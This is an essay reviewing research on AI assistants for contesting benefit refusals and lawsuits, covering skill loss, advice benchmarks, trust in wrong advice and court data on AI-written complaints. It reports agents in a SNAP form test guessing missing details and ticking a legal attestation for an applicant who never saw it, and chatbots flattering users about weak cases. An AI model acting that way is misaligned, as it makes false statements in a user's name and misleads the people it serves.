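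The scoring may have favoured the AI group. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the letters on the same five principles that the lesson taught and the tool applied. Someone who had just seen a letter with short sentences and bold type could score well by copying its look. On a sample of 30 letters, human graders mostly agreed with the model. But when other participants chose which of two applicants to interview, people who had practised with AI had only a small advantage, with their letters winning 54% of comparisons against 50% for people who had practised alone. The paper is also unclear about how many people came back the next day. It gives a response rate of 87% but bases the comparison on 1,294 people, 58% of the total.

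These weaknesses make the benefit less certain, but they don't show that it was a loss. Differences between the tasks better explain the conflict with the other trials. Lira and colleagues point out that a reader can see at a glance what makes a letter good, while the answer to a maths problem doesn't show how to reach it. People who read a rewritten letter saw an example of what they would later have to write, whereas people who copied fractions from GPT-5 saw only the answers.

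### From cover letters to appeals

An appeal letter, like a cover letter, has to persuade a stranger who has many others to read, in about a page. A good appeal also sets out the rule, the evidence and the assessor's error, so a claimant who reads the agent's draft can see how such an argument works. Someone who has never seen a successful appeal might learn more from reading that draft than from struggling for an evening to write her own.

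It is less certain that she could write the next one. The five principles of clear writing apply to every cover letter, but the next refusal she receives might depend on a different rule and evidence. She would need to find the flaw in the decision, which is closer to finding an error in code than to tidying a paragraph. No one has tested whether people can learn to find such flaws from an AI system's finished letters.

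A claimant would also have to read the agent's draft to learn from it. Participants in the cover-letter experiment knew that they would later have to write without AI and could earn money for doing it well. They spent almost four minutes with the tool on average, and 95% of them changed something in its text. Most claimants have no such reason to study an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin predict that people will learn even less from agents than from chatbots, because people using agents don't have to think about what to ask. An agent that files an appeal without showing it to the user gives them no example to learn from.

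The comparison groups in these trials are also misleading because the researchers paid them to do the work, whereas many claimants would give up. In the cover-letter experiment, the group that skipped the practice is most like those claimants, and the people who had used AI went on to write better letters than that group too.

Most people also contest decisions too rarely to stay good at it. If trained pilots forget procedures within four months, someone who appealed once, three years ago, has probably forgotten most of the details, whether or not an agent helped.

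Delegation could do more harm to people who deal with agencies all the time, such as someone who manages a disabled relative's benefits, or a charity adviser. Like the endoscopists, an adviser has skills built over years and a stream of cases that depend on them. If advisers noticed even a few per cent fewer of officials' mistakes when working without AI, it would affect many claimants.

In the worked example with invented numbers, sustained appeals fell from 60 to 18 when an agent became unavailable after people's skills had faded. If instead the shares of people who know they can appeal, who file and who persist each fell by the same proportion as the number of problems solved in Liu and colleagues' trials, there would be about 47 sustained appeals based on the second fractions trial, or 37 based on the reading trial. These shares may not fall as test performance did, but the calculation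 shows how modest losses at several stages can combine into a larger one.

Years of use could also do more harm than a single session. Apart from the school experiment, no randomised trial of learning gave people an assistant for more than 35 minutes. Small losses might accumulate, or people might learn when to rely on an agent and when to think for themselves. The pilots had used automation for years, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much it weakened their skills.

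The warehouse worker's hardest test of unaided ability may come at her hearing, where she has to answer questions about an appeal her agent wrote. The programmers' quiz is the closest parallel in the trials, because they had to explain a system they had just used with an assistant's help. Those who had delegated everything had working code but scored 39% on the quiz. If the worker sends a strong letter without ever asking the agent about it, she could know less about her own case at the hearing than if she had written a weaker letter herself.

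## Tests of assistants' advice and of users' trust in it

A well-written appeal can still cite the wrong rule, and a claimant who can't tell whether it does now depends on an assistant instead of on officials. In recent tests, the best AI systems gave mostly sound advice about benefits, but with gaps that a layperson would struggle to spot. In experiments, people became wary of a bad adviser only when they quickly found out about its mistakes, but a claimant may wait months for a decision.

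### Accuracy on official guidance

The broadest test covers British government guidance. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 22,066 questions and answers from pages of gov.uk, the UK government's website, on subjects such as benefits, taxes and immigration. They put a share of the questions to 11 models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model then split each answer into separate claims, compared them with the expected answer and calculated a score:

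score = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports. *R* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. A perfect answer scores 1.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 0.81 but had a median of 0.96, so at least half of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority scored low enough to pull the average down. Users got little warning of bad answers, since no model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions.

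These scores may be too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about 17 more claims per answer than the expected answer contained. That should have lowered its score a lot, so the small model that checked the claims may have been lenient. Majithia and colleagues also don't report scores by subject, so advice on tax could be much better or worse than the average.

### Accuracy on a person's own case

Questions about one household's circumstances are harder. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on 230 situations involving food stamps (SNAP). One AI model plays the claimant, and the model under test can search the web and ask the claimant questions. A third model grades the advice on about seven criteria per situation, which policy experts approved. The table shows some of the 50 models in the October 2026 ranking.

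| Model | Developer | Criteria met | Cost per test | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 76.9% | $3.95 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 74.9% | $7.48 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 70.6% | $5.95 | 80 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.8% | $2.79 | 26 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Xiaomi | 68.9% | $0.08 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 66.5% | $8.85 | 61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 59.3% | $0.69 | 50 |
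| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 54.3% | $0.22 | 3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, which did best on the British guidance, ranks 42nd here. The ability to report what a government website says is evidently not enough to advise someone on their own case.

The best score has risen since June, when Claude Fable 5 led the ranking. Claude Fable 5 now scores 70.4%, more than six points behind Claude Opus 5. But newer models don't always give better advice. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both score lower than older models from the same companies. Good advice can be cheap, since MiMo V2.6 Pro comes within eight points of the leader for 8 cents. The ranking predates the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November.

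A model can miss a criterion by leaving something out as well as by saying something false, so a score of 77% doesn't mean that 23% of the advice is false. Vals AI described the June results as if it did. One situation concerns how long unused food stamps stay on a card in Missouri, and the criteria include a warning that thieves may target a large balance. Advice without that warning is incomplete but not false. In the published conversation, the model couldn't find out which of two federal options Missouri follows. It told the claimant so and advised her to plan for the stricter one, which is safer than a confident guess.

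Small differences between models' scores mean little. The grading model agreed with human experts on 81% of the 124 criteria on which Vals AI compared them. It is also one of Anthropic's Claude models, so it may give higher scores to answers from Claude models.

These models may be worse at helping people contest a decision than at other tasks. In the June tests, they met an average of 57% of the criteria on questions about refused or stopped benefits and 42% on those about overpayment or suspected fraud, compared with 61% on those about everyday use of the benefit. But the first two figures come from only 14 and 6 questions. The experts found that the models did worst on local offices' unpublished procedures, recent changes in the law, and cases where several rules interact. The warehouse worker's appeal could easily involve all three.

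Errors that discourage a claim are especially hard to discover. Propel, an American company that makes an app for people on food stamps, asked AI models whether someone with $10,000 in savings could get them. Older models suggested that she probably couldn't. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and several others, all since replaced by newer models, correctly answered that 37 states and Washington, DC, have no limit on savings. But anyone who believed the earlier advice would have had no reason to apply, so she would not have received a refusal that might have led her to question it.

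Even tools for lawyers make mistakes about benefit law. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), researchers asked such tools which states help unemployed people start a business while they keep their benefits. Lexis+ AI, a commercial product, found six of the ten states on the US Department of Labor's list. Another system, STARA, found statutes that the department had missed. Another question was about deducting overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, and one error was reading a clause on coordination between agencies as permission to make the deduction. A claimant who got that answer might accept a deduction that she could have challenged.

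### What people ask and what they leave out

The quality of advice also depends on what the person tells the assistant. In the June tests, models met 28% of the criteria on average when they had to answer a single question without searching the web. Searching raised this to 33%, asking the claimant questions raised it to 53%, and doing both raised it to 58%. The size of the gain from asking questions is uncertain, because it was only seven or eight points in an earlier version of the same benchmark.

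*LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) shows the need for it by analysing what people asked a free legal assistant. Frank Bold, a Czech legal organisation, ran the assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 for almost three months in 2023, and 1,252 users sent 3,847 queries within its scope. Half of the queries were at most 117 characters, about one short sentence, and some were a single word, such as "divorce".

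In about 70% of the queries, users gave no facts about their situation. They asked for information about the law in some 65% of queries and asked what to do in 35%, including which procedure to choose, what it would cost and how likely they were to win. Even a good lawyer would need details of the case and knowledge of the local courts to answer questions about what to do. In 71% of queries, users asked an open question without specifying what the answer should cover.

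Kuk and Harasta worry that open questions leave too much to the model, and that skimming a plausible answer gives people a false sense of competence. If the warehouse worker asks only whether she can appeal, she may get a correct summary of the procedure that never mentions the surgeon's report. Other users pasted in documents, email histories and personal details that a lawyer probably wouldn't have needed.

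Leaving out facts isn't always a mistake, since some questions, such as what an easement is, don't depend on the user's circumstances. Users might also have supplied more facts in a normal conversation, but here the assistant couldn't ask follow-up questions and users couldn't reply to its answers. An AI model sorted the queries into these categories and nobody checked its work, so the percentages are approximate. The study didn't assess whether the answers were correct or what users did with them.

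### Agents that fill in the gaps themselves

When a form calls for information the user hasn't provided, an agent can ask the user or guess. For *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP? (Part 1)*, Propel tested the consumer products ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork in April 2026. Staff asked the agents to fill out but not submit online food stamp applications in California and Florida for an invented applicant.

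Both agents found the right websites and started the right application. But the applicant's phone number had one digit too many, and both agents dropped the last digit. Claude had noticed the mistake but didn't ask which digit was wrong. Neither agent had her Social Security number. ChatGPT wrote that she didn't have one, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both ticked a box confirming that she had read a legal statement she had never seen.

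Claude also detected a mismatch between the balance on a bank statement and the one on the form, which a tired applicant might have missed. Neither agent finished within an hour without help.

Propel calls this test exploratory, and agents may have improved in the eight months since. But it illustrates a risk that tests of advice don't cover. A wrong answer in a chat has no effect until the user acts on it, but a wrong entry on a submitted form is a statement to the government in her name. She can catch the error only if she reads the form before it is submitted.

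### Simpler text and comprehension

An assistant might reduce this dependence by helping people understand official documents themselves. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues tested this at Google with 4,563 people. They used a Gemini model to simplify 31 difficult texts without losing information. Each participant read texts from one subject, in the original version, the simplified version or both, and answered multiple-choice questions about them.

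People who could look at the text while answering got 48.2% of the questions right if they had read only the simplified version, compared with 44.3% if they had read the original. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for medical research articles, but only 3.5 points for legal documents such as housing papers and contracts. Readers who had to answer without looking back at the text did worse with either version, but those given the simplified one still scored about 4 points higher overall.

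Readers of simplified texts also felt more confident, and this held for more subjects than the gain in comprehension did. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor measure of understanding. Extra confidence might encourage a claimant to ask questions about a refusal she blames on herself, but it might also lead her to accept a summary she has misunderstood.

The trial probably understates what an assistant can do for a motivated reader. The participants were paid survey-takers with nothing at stake, while a claimant has good reason to read a letter about her income carefully. They also couldn't ask questions, and the model that rewrote the texts, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is several generations old. But the trial included only people whose native or main language was English, so it can't show how much simpler wording would help others. The legal result rests on ten questions about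 five documents, none of which was a refusal letter that the reader had to judge.

### Whether people notice bad advice

People who can't check advice directly might still learn which advisers to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and could change their answers. The researchers secretly told the adviser which answer to argue for, so that on the first four it was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

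When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful adviser 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which was not a clear difference. Trust generally started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. In an experiment comparing AI and human advisers, participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

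People did no better than chance on these puzzles in a preliminary test. The advisers, unlike ordinary assistants, were instructed to win the argument. The first experiment used only 123 students. But a claimant's position is worse in one respect, because if she loses an appeal, she can't easily tell whether the agent's advice was bad, the official made a mistake or the case was weak from the start. If the agent talks her out of appealing, she gets no feedback at all.

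*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, gave less accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. But trust improved accuracy when the chatbot was right, so telling everyone to be more sceptical wouldn't solve this. Digital literacy helped people find the correct answer when the chatbot misled them.

Even professionals find it hard to tell good suggestions from bad ones. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult questions about food stamps. A randomly chosen group worked alone, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers decided in advance how many suggestions would be wrong.

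| Suggestions | Accuracy of the suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped caseworkers on average, but wrong ones greatly reduced their accuracy. On the questions caseworkers found easiest alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, misleading people who would probably have answered correctly. Caseworkers also ignored some good suggestions. On the hardest questions, they answered only 65% correctly when every suggestion was right, up from 22% without suggestions.

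In the same experiment, a chatbot that the company Nava built for such caseworkers got 85% of the questions right, compared with 49% for the caseworkers working alone. The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, although they normally would, and had picked questions on which government staff often make mistakes. Still, advisers at charities are sometimes wrong too, and a claimant may be no better at spotting their mistakes than an agent's.

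### What refused applicants hope for and fear

For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had been refused SNAP benefits at least once. The participants read a mock refusal letter and asked questions of an assistant that the researchers had built with GPT-4o and a state's policy manual.

They expected AI to lower all three kinds of administrative burden:

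- **Learning:** it could explain a vague refusal, show how the agency had calculated a benefit, and help with an appeal or a new application.
- **Compliance:** they wouldn't have to spend an hour on hold or wait days for an email, and might not have to travel to an office.
- **Psychological:** they could ask anything without feeling judged. One participant said, "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care".

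They also described new burdens. One said she would call to ask whether it was safe before giving the assistant her case number, though she regularly emailed the same kind of information to caseworkers. Others said they would check the assistant's answers on a government website or by phoning the office, which would use up some of the time it saved.

Some participants feared losing a caseworker who would help them. When one man had no lease to prove his housing costs, his caseworker had suggested another document that would do. Another participant hoped that an assistant could give similar advice about which expenses to deduct. Others worried that AI would apply the rules more strictly than a person, though that worry applies more to AI that decides claims than to AI that helps claimants. One participant expected AI to be neutral, unlike a caseworker who had recorded a false income in the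 file, but still preferred getting information from caseworkers because of their experience.

Five of the ten participants accepted the assistant's answers without wanting to check them, though the researchers had warned everyone that it could be wrong. Jo and colleagues suggest this trust may be misplaced. This is worrying, but ten interviews can't show how common such trust is among claimants. The participants came from an online forum about food stamps, nine had a bachelor's or professional degree, and they rated their own digital skills highly. People with less education or experience might check less often or avoid the assistant altogether.

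The interviews also took place after a short trial with nothing at stake, and they recorded what people said they would do. In a real case, people might check answers less than they said, for example because they gave up after an hour on hold with the office, or more, because their rent depended on the answer. To find out, researchers would have to follow claimants through real cases and compare the advice they got with what they did.

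### AI that the state uses

Citizens' attitudes to AI in government are a separate matter, but they are relevant to whether people feel able to contest decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a survey experiment with about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. The experiment concerned AI that the state uses for its own work, not agents that citizens use to deal with the state.

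Participants read short descriptions of how officials handle taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some descriptions had humans doing the work, while others had AI making routine tasks more efficient. The AI descriptions raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also raised the feeling of having lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

Other versions mentioned the same benefits but added one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on AI, that nobody could see how it reached its decisions, or that people might be unable to challenge them. All three versions made people trust the government less than when humans did the work. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. In a smaller pre-test, people who read that AI decisions might be hard to challenge were also less likely to believe they could effectively contest unfair treatment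 by the state.

These are reactions to hypothetical descriptions, given minutes after reading them. They can't show whether people would feel the same after a year of quicker tax refunds, or whether those who feel powerless would appeal less often. A citizen's own agent could have quite a different effect, because she chooses it and can dismiss it. She might feel more in control with an agent acting for her, even if she couldn't tell when its advice was wrong.

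## Court records of lawsuits written with AI

Since ChatGPT's release, far more Americans have sued in federal court without a lawyer, and AI probably wrote a growing share of their complaints. These plaintiffs had something to lose, unlike participants in most experiments, and they still rarely win. Self-representation has risen steeply in civil rights cases, but fewer people than before go to court alone over a Social Security benefit, the kind of case closest to the warehouse worker's.

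### Why federal courts are a useful test

Americans call a person who goes to court without a lawyer a "pro se" or self-represented litigant. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) consider federal courts the hardest test for such people. Filing a case costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts. The plaintiff must show that the case belongs in federal court, usually because it involves a federal law or because people from different states are disputing more than $75,000. The complaint, the document that starts the lawsuit, must also contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. In most state courts, the complaint only has to tell the other side what the dispute is about. If AI makes legal documents easier to write, more people should be able to meet these requirements.

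Federal courts also keep good public records, which show whether each side in a case has a lawyer, what kind of dispute it is and how it ended. Anyone can obtain the complaint. The records go back far enough to show what was normal before AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) found that the share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022.

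Few disputes reach federal court. State courts hear more than 90% of American civil cases, including most evictions and debt claims, and a benefit claimant normally has to go through the agency's own appeals before suing.

### More plaintiffs without lawyers

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025 (ending in September), again excluding prisoners. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and in 16.94% afterwards. Before the release, the share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. It didn't jump at the release, but then grew by about 3 points a year and reached 22.3% in the summer of 2025, roughly as one would expect if people took up a new tool gradually.

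Shah and Levy found that at least one side lacked a lawyer in 16.8% of cases in fiscal 2025. Courts received 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an annual average of 23,210 between 2005 and 2022. Plaintiffs account for the increase. Cases with only a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. This matters for contestation because plaintiffs, unlike defendants, have chosen to challenge someone in court.

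Most of the new plaintiffs don't seem to have replaced a lawyer with a chatbot. The number of cases with lawyers fell by only 3% in Cohen-Sasson's data, and Zhang and colleagues report that household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend. Some people may have dropped their lawyers and other clients taken their place, but many of the new plaintiffs would probably not have sued without AI. They resemble the claimants who used to give up and who have little skill to lose by delegating.

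Plaintiffs may also be using AI after they file. Shah and Levy counted the entries made in the first 180 days of each case on its docket, the court's list of filings, orders and hearings. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more early entries per court than before AI. Most of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases where both sides had lawyers, entries per case rose by 23%. The counts include entries from judges and opponents, so they don't show how much of the extra activity came from the plaintiffs.

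### How to tell that AI probably wrote a complaint

Courts don't record who used AI. Cohen-Sasson inferred it from the writing in five steps:

1. Collect 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs from CourtListener, a free online archive of court documents. All came from civil rights cases or from a mixed category called "other statutory", the two areas where self-representation had risen most.
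2. Separate complaints written on a court's standard form from those in free prose, where an AI system's style is easier to see.
3. Measure three features that set AI text apart. Its sentences vary less in length, it uses certain words unusually often, and it has a more varied vocabulary. To measure vocabulary, move a window of, say, 50 words through the text and average the share of different words in it.
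4. Rank every complaint on each feature, with a higher rank for text that looks more like AI. Flag a complaint if its three ranks average above the 75th percentile.
5. Subtract the share of complaints from before ChatGPT that pass the same threshold, because some people simply write that way.

After the subtraction, 13.9% of free-prose complaints since ChatGPT's release looked AI-written, compared with 4.3% of those on standard forms. The share of flagged complaints closely followed the number of ChatGPT users, but any two quantities that grow over the same three years will correlate. The overlap between the three features is better evidence. Before ChatGPT, 2.1% of free-prose complaints scored high on all three, about 1.3 times what chance would produce. Afterwards 8.3% did, or 2.6 times what chance would produce, which suggests that the features have a common cause.

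The method still makes mistakes in both directions. About 17.5% of the closed free-prose cases were flagged, so perhaps a fifth of the flagged plaintiffs wrote their complaints without AI. The method also misses people who used AI for research or translation, or who rewrote its draft in their own words. The flag therefore mainly identifies people who let AI do the writing and changed little, which makes it a rough measure of how much of the drafting they delegated.

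Shah and Levy instead ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It detected AI text in one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then in 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The last figure represents 36 complaints, so the true share could be between about 13% and 24%. Because the sample includes complaints by lawyers, these figures don't show what share of self-represented plaintiffs use AI. The sample probably contains too many complaints by lawyers, since the archive depends on uploads from users who are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers.

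### What happened to the flagged complaints

Cohen-Sasson then compared flagged and unflagged complaints, using only those in free prose from after ChatGPT's release.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court waived the fee because of poverty | 27.3% | 24.4% (not a significant difference) |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
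| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where a court gave judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% (not a significant difference) |

The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work but did worse. The difference in wins means little, because it compares about 3 wins in 47 judgments with about 28 in 333. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, and Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations for it:

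- Chatbots are good at citing law, but judges want facts that make the claim plausible, and only the plaintiff knows those. A dozen precedents wouldn't help the warehouse worker if her complaint left out the surgeon's report.
- When complaints are easy to write, people file weaker cases that they would once have abandoned.
- Chatbots tend to agree with their users, who may come to think a poor case is a good one.

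The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If weaker cases are the reason, AI didn't harm anyone's case, but it helped people start lawsuits they had little chance of winning. Inexperience could also play a part, since more of the flagged plaintiffs were new to court, meaning their names had not appeared earlier in the sample. Some of them may still have sued before in other kinds of cases.

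Part of the gap may come from when the cases were filed. Only closed cases have a result, and the recent cases that have already closed are disproportionately those that a judge threw out early. Because AI use kept growing, flagged complaints are more recent on average, so they would show more early dismissals even if they were as strong as unflagged ones. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that open cases could distort the results.

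Shah and Levy reduced this problem by including only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, so that each had the same amount of time, and looking at those that closed within 180 days. They compared self-represented cases before and after the arrival of AI, regardless of whether a person or AI wrote the complaint.

| Result within 180 days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
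| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that results have hardly changed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) disagrees, because self-represented people now lose less often and settle more often. But plaintiffs whose cases are dismissed usually get nothing, just like those who lose. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76% of closed cases, which means about three more settlements per hundred. That might be a real gain, but the records don't show what anyone received in a settlement.

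Because the number of cases grew so much, more people get something even if the odds are unchanged. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500.

### Whether AI caused the rise

Georgetown Law mainly objects that Shah and Levy can't prove that AI led these people to go to court. Shah and Levy largely concede this. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same moment, so there is no group without it for comparison, and they say they don't claim to identify a causal effect. But in their conclusion they call the increase "technology-driven", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

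The response proposes economic distress as another cause. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. This would explain a rise in self-represented defendants, but their number fell in federal court. Such defendants may well have become more common in state courts, where most debt collectors sue.

Hardship could also lead more people to sue, for instance if they lose their jobs and sue their employers, but that should raise the share of plaintiffs who are poor. Among self-represented plaintiffs, Cohen-Sasson found that the share who qualified for a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with the number of cases, this implies that lawsuits with a waiver grew by about a third and those without one by about 70%. Poorer people sued more often, but most of the increase came from people who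 could pay the fee. They may still have been unable to afford a lawyer, who costs far more than the $405 fee.

Georgetown Law also argues that self-representation rose during the Great Recession and its aftermath, from 10% of cases in 2008 to 14% in 2012. But in the courts' own annual counts, which produced the figure of 16.8%, the share hardly changed over those years. Georgetown's figures probably come from a different database, in which the share was already 14% before ChatGPT and reached almost 20% in 2025. An official at the National Center for State Courts, quoted in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, makes the same argument as Georgetown. The article puts the increase in self-represented cases from 2007 to 2013 at nearly 13%. Between 2022 and 2025, the number grew by 86% in the 89 court districts that Zhang and colleagues studied. Hardship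 can bring people to court without lawyers, but the increase around the Great Recession was much slower than the one after 2022.

The response also notes that filings started to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. That early rise looks like a recovery from the pandemic. In Shah and Levy's data, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in fiscal 2019 to about 12.5%, returned to 14.1% in 2022, and exceeded that level only afterwards.

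Weaker federal enforcement is a better rival explanation for the most recent year. In 2025 the new administration dropped or weakened 42 consumer protection cases, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division stopped bringing new lawsuits. People who might once have hoped the government would sue for them had to file their own suits. This can't explain why the share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024. But the largest increase came in 2025, especially in civil rights cases, and ChatGPT's audience also more than tripled that year, so the two causes are hard to separate.

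Zhang and colleagues use prisoners, who rarely have access to a chatbot, as the nearest thing to a comparison group. Between 2022 and 2025, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' cases within the same districts, or by 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. This rules out causes that affect everyone in a district, such as a new way of counting cases, but not debt or weaker consumer protection, which also affect prisoners less than other people. About 90% of prisoners already represented themselves, so their share also had little room to rise.

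Georgetown Law's last objection is that AI detectors are unreliable. The study that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy didn't include legal documents, and other detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers. Shah and Levy's own test partly addresses this, since it used legal documents and Pangram produced one false alarm in 800. But lawyers wrote many of those complaints, so the error rate could be higher for self-represented immigrants. Georgetown Law also warns that detectors miss AI text that someone has reworded, in which case the true share is above 18%. Cohen-Sasson used a different method and also found a clear rise.

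The rise in AI-written complaints doesn't by itself show how many lawsuits AI caused. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 4,150 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,420 after, so the additional cases make up about 35% of the later total. Cohen-Sasson's method detects AI writing in only 10% to 14% of complaints. Even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without AI, they would account for less than half of the increase. Either many people used AI in ways the method can't detect or other causes contributed substantially, and both explanations are plausible.

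### Whom people are suing

More lawsuits don't necessarily mean more challenges to the state. Zhang and colleagues break down plaintiffs' self-representation by type of case. The last two columns show their shares multiplied by the number of cases, so they are approximate.

| Type of case | Share, 2010–22 | Share, 2025 | Cases a year, 2010–22 | Cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% | 10,100 | 20,200 |
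| Other statutory | 11.2% | 21.5% | 2,700 | 5,900 |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% | 400 | 640 |
| Social Security | 6.4% | 4.0% | 1,150 | 630 |
| Immigration | 27.5% | 24.7% | 900 | 3,100 |

Civil rights cases include suits against police forces and public schools, but also against private employers and landlords. The doubling therefore includes challenges to both officials and other powerful parties, and the figures don't show how much of it concerns the government.

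The number of people representing themselves fell by almost half in Social Security appeals, where the government is always the opponent. One reason is that representatives with capped fees handle most of these claims, so claimants have less need of a chatbot. Shah and Levy also explain that a civil rights plaintiff tells her own story, whereas someone appealing an agency's decision has to find a legal error in an existing file. Current chatbots may be less helpful for finding such errors, or people may be less willing to try. The records cover only federal lawsuits, so AI might still have helped many claimants earlier, in the agency's own appeals. Tribunals in other countries may also have seen a different pattern.

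The share of immigration cases brought by people without lawyers fell below its long-run average, even though the number of these cases more than tripled. Immigration cases of all kinds nearly quadrupled as the government detained more people, and lawyers filed most of the new cases.

Some of them were in Vermont, where the number of self-represented lawsuits rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Almost all were filed by immigrants who had waited a long time, some for two years or more, for a decision on a green card or another application. They asked the court to order the immigration agency to decide. Members of online forums had worked out that Vermont's small federal court was fast, and shared instructions for suing there. The writer of one guide, who admitted knowing nothing about law, got a first draft from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot and paid a freelance lawyer $150 to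 correct it.

This is probably the clearest example in these records of AI helping people contest what the state does. The applicants had noticed that their delays were part of a pattern, found each other and agreed on a tactic. They used these civic skills alongside the software. Still, each applicant asked only for a decision on their own case, and someone who wins that way has less reason to campaign against the delays.

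### Filing, winning and understanding

Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has given people "access to drafting" without equal access to a remedy. Filing still has some value, because even a plaintiff who loses has put her complaint on the public record and made her opponent deal with it. But a right of appeal restrains officials mainly because they might lose. If they learn that judges quickly dismiss complaints written with AI, more complaints won't worry them much. The trial with tenants facing eviction also suggested that help with documents may not be enough.

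Lawyers and litigants described two cases with very different results to Law360 Pulse. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before he sued four universities that had rejected his son, alleging racial discrimination. None took the case, so he and his son wrote the complaints with AI. They have since partly defeated an attempt to get one of the lawsuits dismissed. Zhong also uses AI to look for errors in the other side's documents. In Ohio, a plaintiff filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which the opposing lawyer thinks AI wrote. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. The opposing lawyer believes she would have recovered something if she had hired a lawyer. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, Colbert describes seeing many such documents in 2025 at a law firm for defendants. They looked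 professional but were legally unsound, and took a long time to answer. Colbert's account and the Ohio lawyer's both come from the defendants' side, and lawyers there may remember bad complaints better than good ones.

Plaintiffs might get better results today. These plaintiffs wrote nearly all of their complaints before 2026, often with free chatbots that newer models have since surpassed. On a test of complex legal assignments from Harvey, a legal AI company, the best model met every requirement on about 7% of assignments in May 2026 and 25% in October, according to Zhang and colleagues. The dismissal rates are therefore poor evidence of what a current AI agent could do for a plaintiff who gives it all her documents.

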